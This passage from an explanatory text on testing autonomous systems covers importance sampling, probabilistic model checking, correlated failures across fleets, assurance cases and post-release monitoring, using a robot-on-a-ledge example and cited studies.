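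The most likely failure can account for a small part of the total risk. On the ledge without a tether, the most likely path to a fall is a slip on the first step, with a probability of 1%, but the total chance of a fall is 3.94%. Importance sampling estimates the total. The tester makes failures more common in a simulator, then gives each one a smaller weight to correct for this. The estimate is

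P = (1/N) Σ f(x) · p(x) / q(x).

N is the number of simulated runs, and f(x) is 1 if run x ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. p(x) is the real probability of run x, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

With a 1% chance of a slip and a 10% chance that the tether fails, the chance of a fall per crossing is 0.394%. A tester using ordinary simulation would need about 25,300 crossings to estimate this chance with a typical error of a tenth of its value. If the tester instead simulates crossings with a 20% chance of a slip and a 50% chance of tether failure, a fall on the first step has a weight of (0.01 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.01. Each safe step before the fall multiplies the weight by 0.99 / 0.8.

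| Step on which the robot falls | Expected falls in 1,000 simulated crossings | Weight of each fall | Falls × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| Second | 80 | 0.0124 | 0.99 |
| Third | 64 | 0.0153 | 0.98 |
| Fourth | 51 | 0.0190 | 0.97 |

The last column adds up to 3.94 falls per 1,000 crossings, or 0.394%, which is the correct figure. About 260 simulated crossings now give the same precision as 25,300 before. The tester can also reweight the same runs for a slip chance of 2%, which gives a fall rate of 0.776%, to see how much a wrong probability would matter.

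The method can badly underestimate the probability of failure if the altered simulator rarely produces an important type of failure. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) tested several versions on a simulated F-16 with a system that pulls it out of dives. The aircraft could fail by stalling or by hitting the ground, with a total probability of 0.0611%. The standard versions learned to produce only stalls, and their estimates were more than 99% too low.

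A new version by Kruse and colleagues produced both types of failure, but its estimates were still 49% too low on average. It used about 69,000 simulated flights, and by the usual formula for sampling error, ordinary simulation with that many would typically be off by about 15%. On their four simpler test problems, however, the new version's average error was at most 2.4% with 30,000 runs, where ordinary simulation would typically be off by almost 20%. Importance sampling is thus safest when the tester already knows the main ways a system can fail. Lipkis and Agogino combine it with an adversarial search that looks for them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator whose guarantees hold for a limited number of samples.

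### Checking every case in a model

A probabilistic model checker covers every path in its model, including rare ones that a simulation might miss. To test a system with a fixed policy, the checker replaces each choice of action with the action the policy takes. Only the random outcomes remain, and the checker adds up their probabilities. Suilen and colleagues note that two widely used checkers, PRISM and Storm, also implement methods for robust MDPs, so they can calculate the worst case over an uncertainty set.

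This lets a tester use trial results to check a requirement, such as the 5% limit on falls from the ledge without a tether. The earlier confidence interval for the slip chance, based on 1,000 steps, was 0.5% to 1.8%. That puts the chance of a fall between 2.0% and 7.0%, so the tester cannot yet decide whether the robot meets the limit. The interval from 10,000 steps is narrower, at 0.8% to 1.2%. That puts the chance of a fall between 3.2% and 4.7%, so the robot meets the limit.

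*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends such checks to systems in which several agents act at the same time. In one example, two robots each have to reach a goal without crashing. With exact probabilities, their chances of success add up to 0.92, out of a possible 2. When each uncertain transition probability can be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, the guaranteed total is only 0.84. In a larger version with 20,450 states, the total falls from 0.49 to 0.40, and the calculation takes 48 minutes instead of 9 seconds. Checks are faster when the agents have directly opposed goals, and He and Parker checked such models with more than two million states within two hours.

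Their method, like most robust planners, assumes that an outcome with zero probability in the model is impossible. *Modeling Unpredictable or Random Environments* (Wing, 2001) describes two traditional ways to deal with unforeseen events. One limits the guarantee to stated conditions, which leaves everything else uncovered. The other adds to every state an "unexpected event" that always leads to a fault. The checker then almost always reports that the system can fail, which is true but of little use.

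An upper bound on the probability of unexpected events gives a more useful answer. Suppose that events missing from the robot's model happen on at most 0.1% of steps and always cause a fall. The chance of a fall is then at most 4.33% per crossing, which is still below the 5% limit. To justify the 0.1% figure, the tester needs to observe about 3,000 steps without any such event. Trials can therefore put an upper bound on the total risk from unknown outcomes without identifying them, but only for conditions like those in the test.

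### Which outcomes each method can reveal

| Method | Main assumption | Low-probability outcomes | Wrong probabilities | Outcomes missing from the system's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | The test resembles real use | Only if the test is long enough | Yes, with enough trials | Only if they happen during the test |
| Fault injection | The faults resemble real ones | Yes | No | Yes, if the tester thinks of them |
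| Adaptive stress testing | The simulator is realistic | Yes, but it may miss some | No | Yes, if the simulator includes them |
| Importance sampling | The simulator's probabilities are right and the samples cover all important failures | Yes, including their total probability | Only how much an assumed error would matter | Yes, if the simulator includes them |
| Probabilistic model checking | The checker's model contains every relevant outcome | Yes, all those in the model | Only how much errors within the uncertainty set would matter | Only if the tester adds them |

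The last column concerns the system's own model. A tester can simulate a collapse of the ledge even if the robot's designer never thought of one, which is a good reason to have different people design and test a system. If the tester hasn't thought of it either, only trials or real use can reveal it.

### Failures that strike many copies at once

A company can collect test data faster by running many copies of a system, but this works only for failures that affect each copy independently. Suppose 1,000 robots each work for one day without falling. By the 3/n rule, the chance that a robot falls from an independent cause is below about 0.3% per day. For causes that affect all the robots together, such as rain or a faulty update, the company has observed only one day. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the daily chance of a fall, so the test barely limits the risk from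 shared causes.

The average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen independently or all at once. If each robot independently has a 1% chance of falling on any day, the company loses about ten of its 1,000 robots a day and can plan for that. If a shared fault makes all of them fall on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but the company loses all 1,000 on the same day.

A test for shared failures has to cause the same fault in many copies simultaneously. Before the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a test of one Waymo taxi at a junction with dark traffic lights could have gone perfectly, because remote staff would have answered its request for help immediately. A simulation of hundreds of taxis asking for help together could have revealed the backlog of requests. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues recommend measuring how several agents perform when they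 run together. Releasing an update to a few copies first limits the damage if the update is faulty, provided the fault appears before the wider release.

### Combining tests with an argument about the design

Airliners meet targets that no test could confirm, and Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to combining tests with knowledge of how the system works. Engineers set out this reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. For the tethered robot, the main claim might be that it falls on fewer than 1% of crossings. The supporting claims might be that it slips on fewer than 2% of steps, that the tether holds at least nine times out of ten, and that the robot stays at home when it rains. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence, such as trials on the ledge, drop tests and an inspection of the rain sensor.

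A sound argument about the design makes test results much more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing. An aircraft type can also enter service without evidence for its whole service life. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of tests are enough to start, and the first year's experience then supports the second.

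Most of this confidence comes from the design argument, not the tests. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a system has no faults and a 5% chance that it fails at some unknown constant rate. After n hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most 3.6%, whatever that rate is. If the initial confidence that the system has no faults is 50%, the limit rises to about 40%.

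Learned systems are too opaque to justify such confidence, so an assurance case for one has to rely more on simpler parts, such as a tether or a guard. The case is also unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. If the robot's rain sensor cannot detect ice, neither the drop tests nor the trials on dry rock will reveal the problem.

### Monitoring after release

Real use can reveal outcomes that designers and testers failed to imagine, but somebody has to notice and record them. Pan and colleagues recommend a formal process in which developers report each failure, analyse its cause, correct it and check whether the correction worked. In aviation, regulators require prompt reports of incidents and can ground a whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety,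 even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

Counts of failures are hard to interpret without a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. They looked for trends in the monthly number per mile driven. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the counts varied more from month to month than independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the decline could easily have been due to chance. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI still clearly improved.

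Monitoring can be slow to detect a change in a small probability. Suppose the robot's slip chance rises from 1% to 2% because its feet have worn smooth. Each slip doubles the odds that the chance is 2% rather than 1%, and each safe step lowers them slightly. On average, it takes about 770 steps, including 15 slips, before the evidence favours 2% over 1% by twenty to one. The robot would fall 15 times over those steps without a tether, or once or twice with a tether that holds nine times out of ten.

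Systems that record the failures they recovered from can give earlier warning than those that record only accidents. Silent failures appear in neither record, so developers must also check a random sample of results that look normal. If they check 100 of an agent's price look-ups each week against a second source and find no errors, they can conclude that fewer than about 3% of that week's prices were wrong.
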